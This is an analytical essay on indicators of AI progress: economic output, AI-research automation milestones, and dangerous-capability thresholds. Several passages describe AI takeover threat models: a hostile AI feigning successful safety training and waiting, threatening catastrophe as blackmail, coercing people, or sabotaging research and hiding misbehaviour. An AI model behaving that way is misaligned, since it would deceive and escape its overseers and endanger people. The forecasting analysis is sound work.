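The Stanford lab added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. Interest rates should rise when people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save. In July 2026 six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even the strong evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an old trend can qualify just by continuing. The lab compares each series with the range it would probably have covered if its trend had gone flat in 2010, and counts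 anything in the top 5% as strong. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in private fixed assets, continue upward trends that began long before ChatGPT.

Haver Analytics, an economic data company, looked at labour's share in US private business through the first quarter of 2026 and concluded that the fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". In an earlier edition of the tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Phil Trammell likewise saw little evidence in macroeconomic data of a rapid wave of automation.

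### Acemoglu's estimate

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on output before it appears in the statistics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu calculates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving. This follows from Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one task raises economy-wide productivity in proportion to that task's share of the economy.

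1. AI can affect 19.9% of tasks by value, an estimate that comes from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves about 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks, judging from experiments with early language models. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.
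4. 0.046 × 0.15 is about 0.007, so productivity rises by roughly 0.7% over ten years.

That is less than 0.1% a year, whereas US productivity, by the same kind of measure, grew by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. But the result depends heavily on its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) starts from an experiment in which AI made workers 1.81 times as productive, and assumes that better models will cut the time per task by another 8% a year. By the middle of the decade, workers would be about 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. Multiplying 0.199 by 1.751 and 0.57 gives a 19.9% rise in economy-wide productivity, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

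Much of the difference comes from how the paper uses the formula. Acemoglu multiplies by a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time to do the same work, so the saving is 64%, which makes the formula give about 7%. The paper also leaves out Acemoglu's second step. If only 23% of the exposed tasks are worth automating, the gain falls below 2%.

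*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he excludes the most important channel, AI's effect on science and research. It argues that even a mild change there, such as more fields making discoveries with deep learning, could double the rate of productivity growth. His formula is also designed for small changes to existing tasks. It can estimate how modest AI would affect output, but it can't rule out a transformation that its assumptions exclude.

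### Revenue and the case for slower timelines

Companies report revenue every quarter, and interpreting the figures requires no theory about tasks. Ege Erdil prefers revenue because he doubts that any other trend can be used to predict when AI will have a transformative impact. No test captures AI's ability to do remote work, and labour's share of the US economy, if extrapolated, would put full automation a century or more away. He suspects that many forecasters are really extrapolating how impressive AI seems.

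Erdil's measure in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) is the revenue of Nvidia, a chip company that sells to AI developers and large technology firms. He first estimates how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and by Dingel and Neiman's figures remote jobs account for 46% of wages, so remote work is worth $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. He lowers it to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

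If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil expects something in between. He notes that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then doubled at most twice more, after inflation, over the next quarter-century.

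Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years, 10 fewer than he gave earlier in 2025 when he looked back on *AI Timelines*. He puts the probability of full automation within 10 years at about 30%. A separate calculation supports the median. He expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, because its advantage over the brain shrinks as tasks get harder. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at open-ended online research. If chips keep improving, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had less than a thousandth of the brains' total.

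The slowdown Erdil predicted had not arrived by mid-2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to July, to $96.2 billion, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Erdil had said he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling for eight years, so one more doubling is only weak evidence against him. His $20 trillion threshold may be a bigger problem, because it depends on buyers paying about as much for AI as for the workers it replaces. If competition made AI far cheaper than people, AI could do all remote work while revenue remained well below the threshold.

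The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, also uses AI company revenue to anchor its forecasts. The group expects AI progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research, which could happen while most other jobs are unchanged. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, his former colleague at Epoch AI, expect the acceleration to come from broad automation instead. As AI does more of the world's work, output rises, and people reinvest it in chips, data centres and better technology. On this view economic growth helps AI progress accelerate, so a measure of growth would not simply lag behind the important change. Erdil calculated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly equal to world output per person, and took this as evidence that AI was not yet unusually productive. The figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release, even though the models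 had improved dramatically.

Investment gives an earlier signal than revenue. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if the firms are preparing for a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. However, investment reflects what firms believe AI will do, which could be wrong, so it lacks the main advantage of economic measures, which is that they record what AI has already done.

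### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University judge AI's impact by its economic effects because they think better models change little until people reorganise their work around them. They call their framework AI as Normal Technology, although they agree that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products with them, early users try the products, and organisations and rules adapt. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI especially fast.

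His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and kept everything else the same, which brought little benefit. The gains came when they rearranged their factories around the assembly line, which they could do because electricity can be delivered wherever a machine is placed. That took about 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

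Slow adoption may also mean that users know something test scores don't measure. If an AI agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can use it for those. An agent that succeeds equally often but fails unpredictably is nearly useless for unsupervised work, yet both get the same score on the usual tests. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, including whether an agent can detect its own failures and whether its mistakes are recoverable. Over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

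Even a reliable agent would leave much of a software engineer's job undone. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By the bottleneck formula, an AI that wrote and debugged code instantly would make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster.

Narayanan's claim applies only if there is no discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and electricity is only one precedent. But if AI follows the same pattern, the transformation will be visible in economic output only decades after the technology that caused it.

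### The problem of changing prices

Output figures might also fail to show the transformation while it is happening. To compare output in different years, statisticians have to choose which prices to use, and the choice makes a large difference when some goods become much cheaper than others. Suppose a country spends $100 on information services and $100 on housing. AI then cuts the price of information services by 99%, and people use ten times as much of them, while housing stays the same. At the old prices, output rises from $200 to $1,100, more than fivefold. At the new prices, it rises from $101 to $110, or about 9%.

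John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and Trammell have both pointed out this problem. Goods that become very cheap lose their weight in the total, so growth mostly reflects whatever the new technology has not revolutionised. Growth could stay smooth through a huge jump in AI capabilities, so its past smoothness is poor evidence that AI will advance smoothly.

Keeping the old prices would cause the opposite problem. A modern phone contains billions of transistors, so even at one dollar each, well below their 1960 price, a single phone would count as billions of dollars of output.

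Since 1996, US statisticians have compromised by comparing each year with the next using the prices of both, then linking the comparisons in a chain. If the price in the example fell gradually and people kept responding to it in the same way, chained output would grow by a factor of about 1.8. It would never quite double, however far the price of information services fell. The bottleneck formula gives the same limit when half of the work becomes instant. In both cases, the gain is limited by the part that doesn't improve, which in the example is housing. The chained figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how much better off people are, but a bad measure of how capable AI has become. Wentworth's objection is strongest against forecasters who use it to measure capability.

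The effect has been small so far. Nordhaus studied 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of spending. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share rose while its prices fell. He also tested whether official figures miss large gains from computers. If they did, the industries that use computers would show unexplained productivity growth, and he found no broad sign of this up to 2014. Neither result rules out a larger distortion if AI makes many more goods nearly free.

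Economic measures can also be much narrower than total output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of housing and medicine, so that very strong AI exists without making everybody rich. Someone replying to it asks which metric would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment figures for typists would have shown it, but only to someone who already knew to watch that occupation.

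## The view that automation of AI research matters first

Many forecasters think AI research is the occupation to watch. If AI could do this research, each improvement in AI would help produce the next. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further advance to take more effort than the last. AI progress would then speed up sharply, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

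A measure averaged over all jobs would barely change at first if AI research were automated, because few people are AI researchers. Total output and the share of jobs AI could do might rise quickly once the improved systems learned other jobs, but AI would already be advancing much faster by then. People who wanted to prepare for the acceleration, or prevent it, would have lost much of the time they needed.

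### Why AI might take over research early

AI researchers are trying to automate their own job, so they already know what the work involves, can see where a model goes wrong, and can judge its output themselves. A company that wants AI to settle insurance claims, by contrast, has to ask claims handlers what they do.

Computers can also check many of the results. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that developers train a model on such work by letting it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to success, with a program doing the scoring. Automatic checks also help when the model is in use. It can write tests, run its program against them and correct the program until it passes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that AI increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too,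 and he considers this enough to automate a major component of AI R&D.

Adopting AI should be simpler for AI developers than for the rest of the economy. The decades of adaptation that Narayanan describes involve labour laws, training and many separate employers, but an AI developer can reorganise its own staff without persuading customers or regulators. Even the slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* has few barriers to using AI inside the major AI companies.

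AI developers will also pay high prices for this work. Programmers are expensive, so there is a large market for AI that can code, and an AI developer benefits further if that AI helps it finish its next model sooner. Most employers would have little reason to use AI agents that cost as much per hour as a senior engineer, but an AI developer racing its competitors might run thousands of them.

However, machines can check only part of research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two very large software projects and one AI research task. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on the software. On the research task, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding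 which ones to pursue. The comparison is a little unfair because the research task was to improve something that people had already optimised well. Three projects are also a small sample. But the results fit Greenblatt's view that most research at AI companies requires either expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try and what the results mean.

Whether AI takes over research early therefore depends largely on how soon it acquires that judgment. Wiblin thinks the messier parts of research could lag many years behind coding. AI might then do most of an accountant's work before it could run a research project, and a measure averaged over all jobs wouldn't be late after all. Greenblatt thinks AI could greatly speed up research before its judgment matches that of the best researchers. As he understands it, much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so AI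 agents that worked like very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could help a lot if people supplied the ideas.

### Cotra's removal test

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, which measures AI capabilities, defined "full automation of AI R&D" early in 2026 by imagining that the leading AI company fired all its technical staff. AI would have reached the milestone if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks then slowed by less than 25%. She called that threshold "pretty arbitrary", but the choice matters because when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple their median forecast.

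In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a later post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes three points along the way:

- Adequacy is the first time AI can make any progress without people, however slowly.
- Parity is the first time that removing AI would slow progress more than removing people would.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing people would make progress faster.

No major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy. Farm machinery has made agriculture far more productive than it was in the year 1000, but without people to do farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have then. Removing the machines might cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to nearly 200% because farmers and machines make each other more productive. Chess is an example of supremacy, because a person who joins a strong chess program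 can at best agree with all its moves.

The table applies the test to an imaginary AI company as its AI improves. At each stage, progress with both people and AI is set to 100.

| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Cotra's earlier threshold | 76 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

At parity, the company would lose 55% of its progress without people and 60% without AI. People are still very useful because they remain better than AI at many important parts of the work. Cotra's earlier threshold comes somewhat later than parity, when the company could manage without people and lose a modest amount of progress.

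She applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which covers everything that goes into building and running AI systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them and power plants. When she wrote the post, she thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in research, and that a company staffed entirely by agents would get stuck within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy, and she expected it to do so within a couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years. With parity, there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, and she expected supremacy within one more year.

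Production comes later in her forecast because it requires mining, manufacturing and control of robots. She expects the AI that emerges from automated research to learn these skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Production supremacy would go well beyond self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing if every human died.

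According to Redwood Research, Cotra's median date for research parity is early 2030 and her median for production parity is mid-2032. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although his version of production parity also covers the ability to win wars. He warns that the gap between two medians overstates the likely wait between the events, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time and those chances accumulate in the later date. For example, his medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years.

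The interval most open to doubt in Cotra's forecast is the single year between parity and supremacy. It assumes that a shortage of researchers limits AI progress. If researchers mostly wait for chips to run their experiments, adding millions more researchers will help much less. So far, though, she has tended to underestimate AI progress, at least for software. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found that the software forecasts she had made only a month earlier, on 14 January, were much too conservative.

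### The automated coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, essentially applies Cotra's parity to coding, one part of research. It says an automated coder exists if the leading AI company, forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than its use of AI for coding. Despite the name, the definition allows for engineers who still contribute a good deal, and the company would keep the researchers who decide what to build.

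In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their forecasts became slightly earlier again in August.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down substantially. At that milestone, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Since coding is part of research, an automated coder should exist by then too. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

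The change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, so the new forecasts depend heavily on a very uncertain number.

The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI can complete with a stated reliability. In August the group listed two serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend in time horizons will accelerate.

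The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Since an uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, the group measures how long uplift minus one takes to double. Suppose uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 in six months. The part due to AI has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and if the trend continues, uplift reaches 3 after another six months and 5 six months after that. The forecaster extends the trend until uplift reaches the level an automated coder would provide, and also has to estimate that level by judgment.

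METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, AI software has to become about 4.5 to 67 times better for that share to rise from 50% to 73%. If software improves fivefold each year, the rate assumed for January 2026, this step alone takes 11 months to just over two and a half years. METR calls the model's inputs basically "educated guesses", and the wide range shows how little anyone knows about how improvements in AI software affect the share of research it can automate.

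### How the measures can disagree

Suppose a company's research project used to take 100 hours of staff time, with 25 spent coding and 75 spent choosing ideas, planning and monitoring experiments, and interpreting the results. AI now writes 80% of the code in almost no time but helps with nothing else. The staff still need 5 hours for the remaining code and 75 for everything else, so the project takes 80 hours.

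| Measure | Result for this company |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 80% |
| Share of research led by AI, weighted by the original hours | 20% |
| Uplift per researcher | 1.25x |
| Fall in progress if the company removes AI | 20% |
| Fall in progress if the company removes people | 100% |

By Cotra's test, the company's AI hasn't even reached adequacy, though someone who saw only the first figure might think the company had nearly automated its research. By the bottleneck formula, uplift would rise only to 1.33 even if AI wrote the rest of the code instantly. Uplift could also be lower than the table shows. If the staff needed 20 hours to check the AI's code, the project would take 100 hours again and AI would provide no uplift, though it would still write 80% of the code.

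The share of code that AI writes can also understate its effect on progress. If AI wrote no code but chose experiments so well that half of them became unnecessary, the company might progress almost twice as fast. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* acknowledges this possibility, but calculates that if AI provides little help with even 1% of the research workload, progress can be at most about 100 times faster.

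The 80% in the example is realistic, since Anthropic gives that figure for its own merged code, but the 25% is invented. Wiblin doubts that unlimited instant code would necessarily double the speed of Anthropic's research. He also notes that coding takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it, so further gains in coding matter less. Perhaps this is why heavy use of AI in research has not settled the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where the two sides were already clear. Some observers take such use as a sign that full automation is coming, and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

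The share of research that AI leads covers much more of the work than code share does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The original O*NET is too vague for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

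The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI admits, and a simple count of tasks would give writing a memo the same weight as deciding whether to scale up a new training method. Some tasks could also disappear without anyone automating them. For instance, AI systems may not need memos to communicate with each other. A list based on how people do research would be little use if AI made progress in a completely different way.

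Uplift per researcher is closer to what forecasters want to know, because it accounts for time spent on checking and on work that AI can't do. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so staff surveys can easily overstate the uplift. Randomised trials, which compare similar work with and without AI, avoid that problem but have had mixed results so far. According to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra would like companies to run their own trials when they introduce new AI products internally.

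These figures are weak measures of AI's research judgment, which needs to be tested separately. Anthropic looked at cases in which its researchers thought they had taken the wrong direction, and found that its Mythos model would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. Wiblin notes that the 64% comes from cases picked because the researchers had made mistakes, and that AI models judged which direction was better.

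### What outsiders can observe

The removal test describes the goal better than the other measures, but nobody can run it. A company would have to send all its researchers home long enough to see whether progress continued, and no company would do so while it still needed them. The test would also take a long time. Cotra imagines tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code and still advancing the field a little over several years. She concedes that AI could pass adequacy without anyone noticing, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely manage it. Parity may be easier to recognise, but it too requires a guess about how a company would perform without its AI or its staff.

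A forecaster can look instead for signs that a company is already using AI in place of people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this and related purposes. One is a list of which actions AI may take at a company without human approval and which require it. Another uses time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their day, which would show whether work was moving from coding to supervision. Chan and colleagues recommend combining several metrics because each has gaps. Benchmarks, for instance, mostly cover software engineering, and a rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

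Outsiders could use public sources to estimate some of the metrics, such as the number of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power between activities. These figures can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes on computing, since it should rise as AI replaces staff. But according to Wiblin, the rental price of a chip from 2022 rose by 50% in about half a year, and such an increase could raise computing's share of the budget even if AI replaced no staff.

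AI companies hold the most informative data and have reasons to be selective about what they publish. Strong benchmark results help them with marketing and recruitment, and they can leave weak results unreported. They also have reason to withhold evidence that AI does better without people, which could alarm the public, or that it still needs them, which could undermine claims about their products. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments develop systems for companies to report confidentially, possibly with results combined across the industry. The measures they suggest include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the number of times an AI system has tried to sabotage research or hide its misbehaviour.

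## The view that security-relevant abilities matter most

Automated research worries many forecasters because of what the resulting systems might be able to do. People mainly concerned about a catastrophe or an AI takeover can try to measure those abilities directly, by testing whether AI can break into well-defended computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, talk people into acting against their own interests, or out-plan anyone who tries to stop it.

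Job counts and output figures are slow to reflect security-relevant abilities because they add up work across the whole economy. A catastrophe might need only one group with one copy of a model, and that group might pay far more for it than any employer would. Suppose AI could do only 2% of the world's paid work, but that 2% included finding unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. A security agency would already have good reason to worry, even though a forecaster who tracked jobs would think the technology had a long way to go.

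### Kokotajlo's argument against output

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that faster growth is a weak guide to the point of no return. AI's abilities would cause both, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. He thought it very unlikely that anything other than AI, such as fusion power or space mining, would speed up world growth in the next twenty years. The point of no return could be the day an AI seizes power, but it will probably be earlier, such as the day developers deploy the system or finish training it. It could even come years before that, if weaker systems have already changed events for the worse.

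He gives several reasons why growth might take longer. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Automating jobs may also require AI that is cheaper than people, whereas a political faction could rely on a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run. A hostile AI might not have to seize power openly. If it persuaded the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, it would benefit from waiting. Rival superpowers might also withhold their best AI from the economy.

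Kokotajlo also sketches an argument that economic growth is a poor guide whether or not the strategically important skills arrive together. If they arrive together, AI may go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply, with growth speeding up only after people have lost control. If they arrive separately, the skills that boost the economy could come before or after the ones that threaten control.

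The first half of the fork is weaker because skills can arrive together without arriving suddenly. If AI improved at everything over fifteen years, mediocre versions would earn money long before the best version could overpower anyone, and economic growth might give years of warning. Mertens and colleagues measured broad, gradual improvement on text-based tasks, which looks more like this scenario than a sudden jump, though their tasks reveal little about strategy or war. Kokotajlo claims only that a fast takeoff is more likely if the skills come together, which is compatible with gradual improvement.

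The delays between gaining these abilities and seeing their effects matter just as much. Suppose AI gains the abilities needed for rapid growth in 2030 and the abilities needed to take control in 2032. If the economy takes five years to respond and a takeover takes one, people lose control in 2033, two years before growth speeds up. If both delays are one year, growth speeds up in 2031 and gives two years of warning. But if the abilities also arrive in the same year, growth speeds up just as people lose control and gives no warning. Similar delays therefore make output a useful proxy only if the economic abilities come first.

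Christiano, whose output test Kokotajlo was criticising, still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo recalls Christiano telling him that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy each generation and speed up the economy months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but still thought most of the risk came from scenarios in which the point of no return came before growth sped up.

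Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. He thinks people outside Europe had passed a point of no return by then, because they could do little to stop European dominance.

The example shows that conquest can come before a worldwide boom, but economic data might have given some warning. Britain's population, a rough guide to output before industrialisation, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Growth in world output seems to have risen too, from roughly 0.1% a year to nearly 0.3%, although estimates for those centuries are very uncertain. Someone watching the most advanced countries might therefore have noticed a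 change. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, and he had already warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

Kokotajlo calls his view a "strong opinion, lightly held". Uncertainty about which event will come first is a good reason to distrust economic output as a measure, but it doesn't show that tests of dangerous abilities would do much better. Such tests avoid the economic delay, but forecasters still have to guess how long an ability will take to lead to a loss of control. Kokotajlo would rather judge the speed of a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn and how many projects are at the frontier. He admits that these conditions lack precise criteria.

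### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed a more concrete milestone, self-sufficiency, in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. An AI population, together with its machines and infrastructure, is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. AI systems would have to operate robots that repaired power stations, mined quartz, turned it into silicon wafers and made the wafers into chips. As materials and energy sources ran out, they would have to find new ones, which would eventually require science beyond what people know.

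Cotra wants to forecast whether AI could take over the world, and her milestone is closely tied to the worst version of that, in which AI kills everyone. An AI that did this before it was self-sufficient would not survive either. That would deter most systems that wanted to survive, but Kokotajlo's scenarios include AI that wants a catastrophe anyway or threatens one as blackmail.

Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI were able to maintain power stations but people still did the work, there might be too few robots to keep the grid running after the people died. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can once AI can handle the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay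 adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She wants a forecasting target that exposes real disagreements about the future, such as whether the delay would be much longer. She thinks people interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" too differently for forecasts about them to expose such disagreements.

Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. But AI might not need to be self-sufficient to take over. It could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed, or control the world while people still did essential physical work. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. She considered forecasting when AI systems could take over if they all worked together, which would be more direct, but found it too unclear what would count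 as a takeover, while self-sufficiency is easier to define.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated Cotra's forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's doubts come largely from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots have to do much more, and Lee thinks they are nowhere near matching the touch and precision of the human hand. He also thinks a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week can't economically replace a human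 body that works for decades. Even with a good prototype, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion robots that were cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor, so better AI could make the existing bodies much more useful. She believes factories already make thousands or tens of thousands a year. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, total output would reach about 1 million robots after seven years, 10 million after ten and 100 million after a little over thirteen. The forecasts depend partly on how many robots an AI population would need. Cotra speaks of millions, which would fit her ten-year forecast, but Lee's 100 million would not, even if no robots wore out.

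Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to keep the machines running. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because the workers know a great deal that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that this knowledge is valuable enough for developers to train AI on it, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

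Robots can't do a small part of each job. If they do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1%. Lee expects specialised robots working alongside people to be cheaper than humanoids for most tasks, so firms may have little reason to replace the people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. She also thinks superintelligent AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

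Lee cites real examples of slow progress, while Cotra's main replies depend on AI that doesn't exist yet. However, his case is less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. He agrees that AI could in theory run a society a decade or more before robots could replace people, if people wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them. He hopes they would refuse, and he thinks AI would need tens of millions of obedient people, far more than the thousand Cotra suggested.

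Cotra wants to track how many people AI still depends on. She guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep AI running without everyone else. To estimate the number, researchers would have to map which tasks people still do in chipmaking, power production and the rest of the supply chain. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

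### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers already test for some dangerous abilities. They publish frameworks that list the abilities that would lead them to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic has called these "if-then" commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* labels the first threshold CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* labels the second CB-2.

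| Threshold | What the model has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal |
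| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
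| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon, with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It also requires them during the development of a Critical model, and its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified those safeguards.

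Some of the thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's footnote to CB-2 suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Without a fixed baseline, a new model might seem to add little danger simply because earlier models already gave dangerous help.

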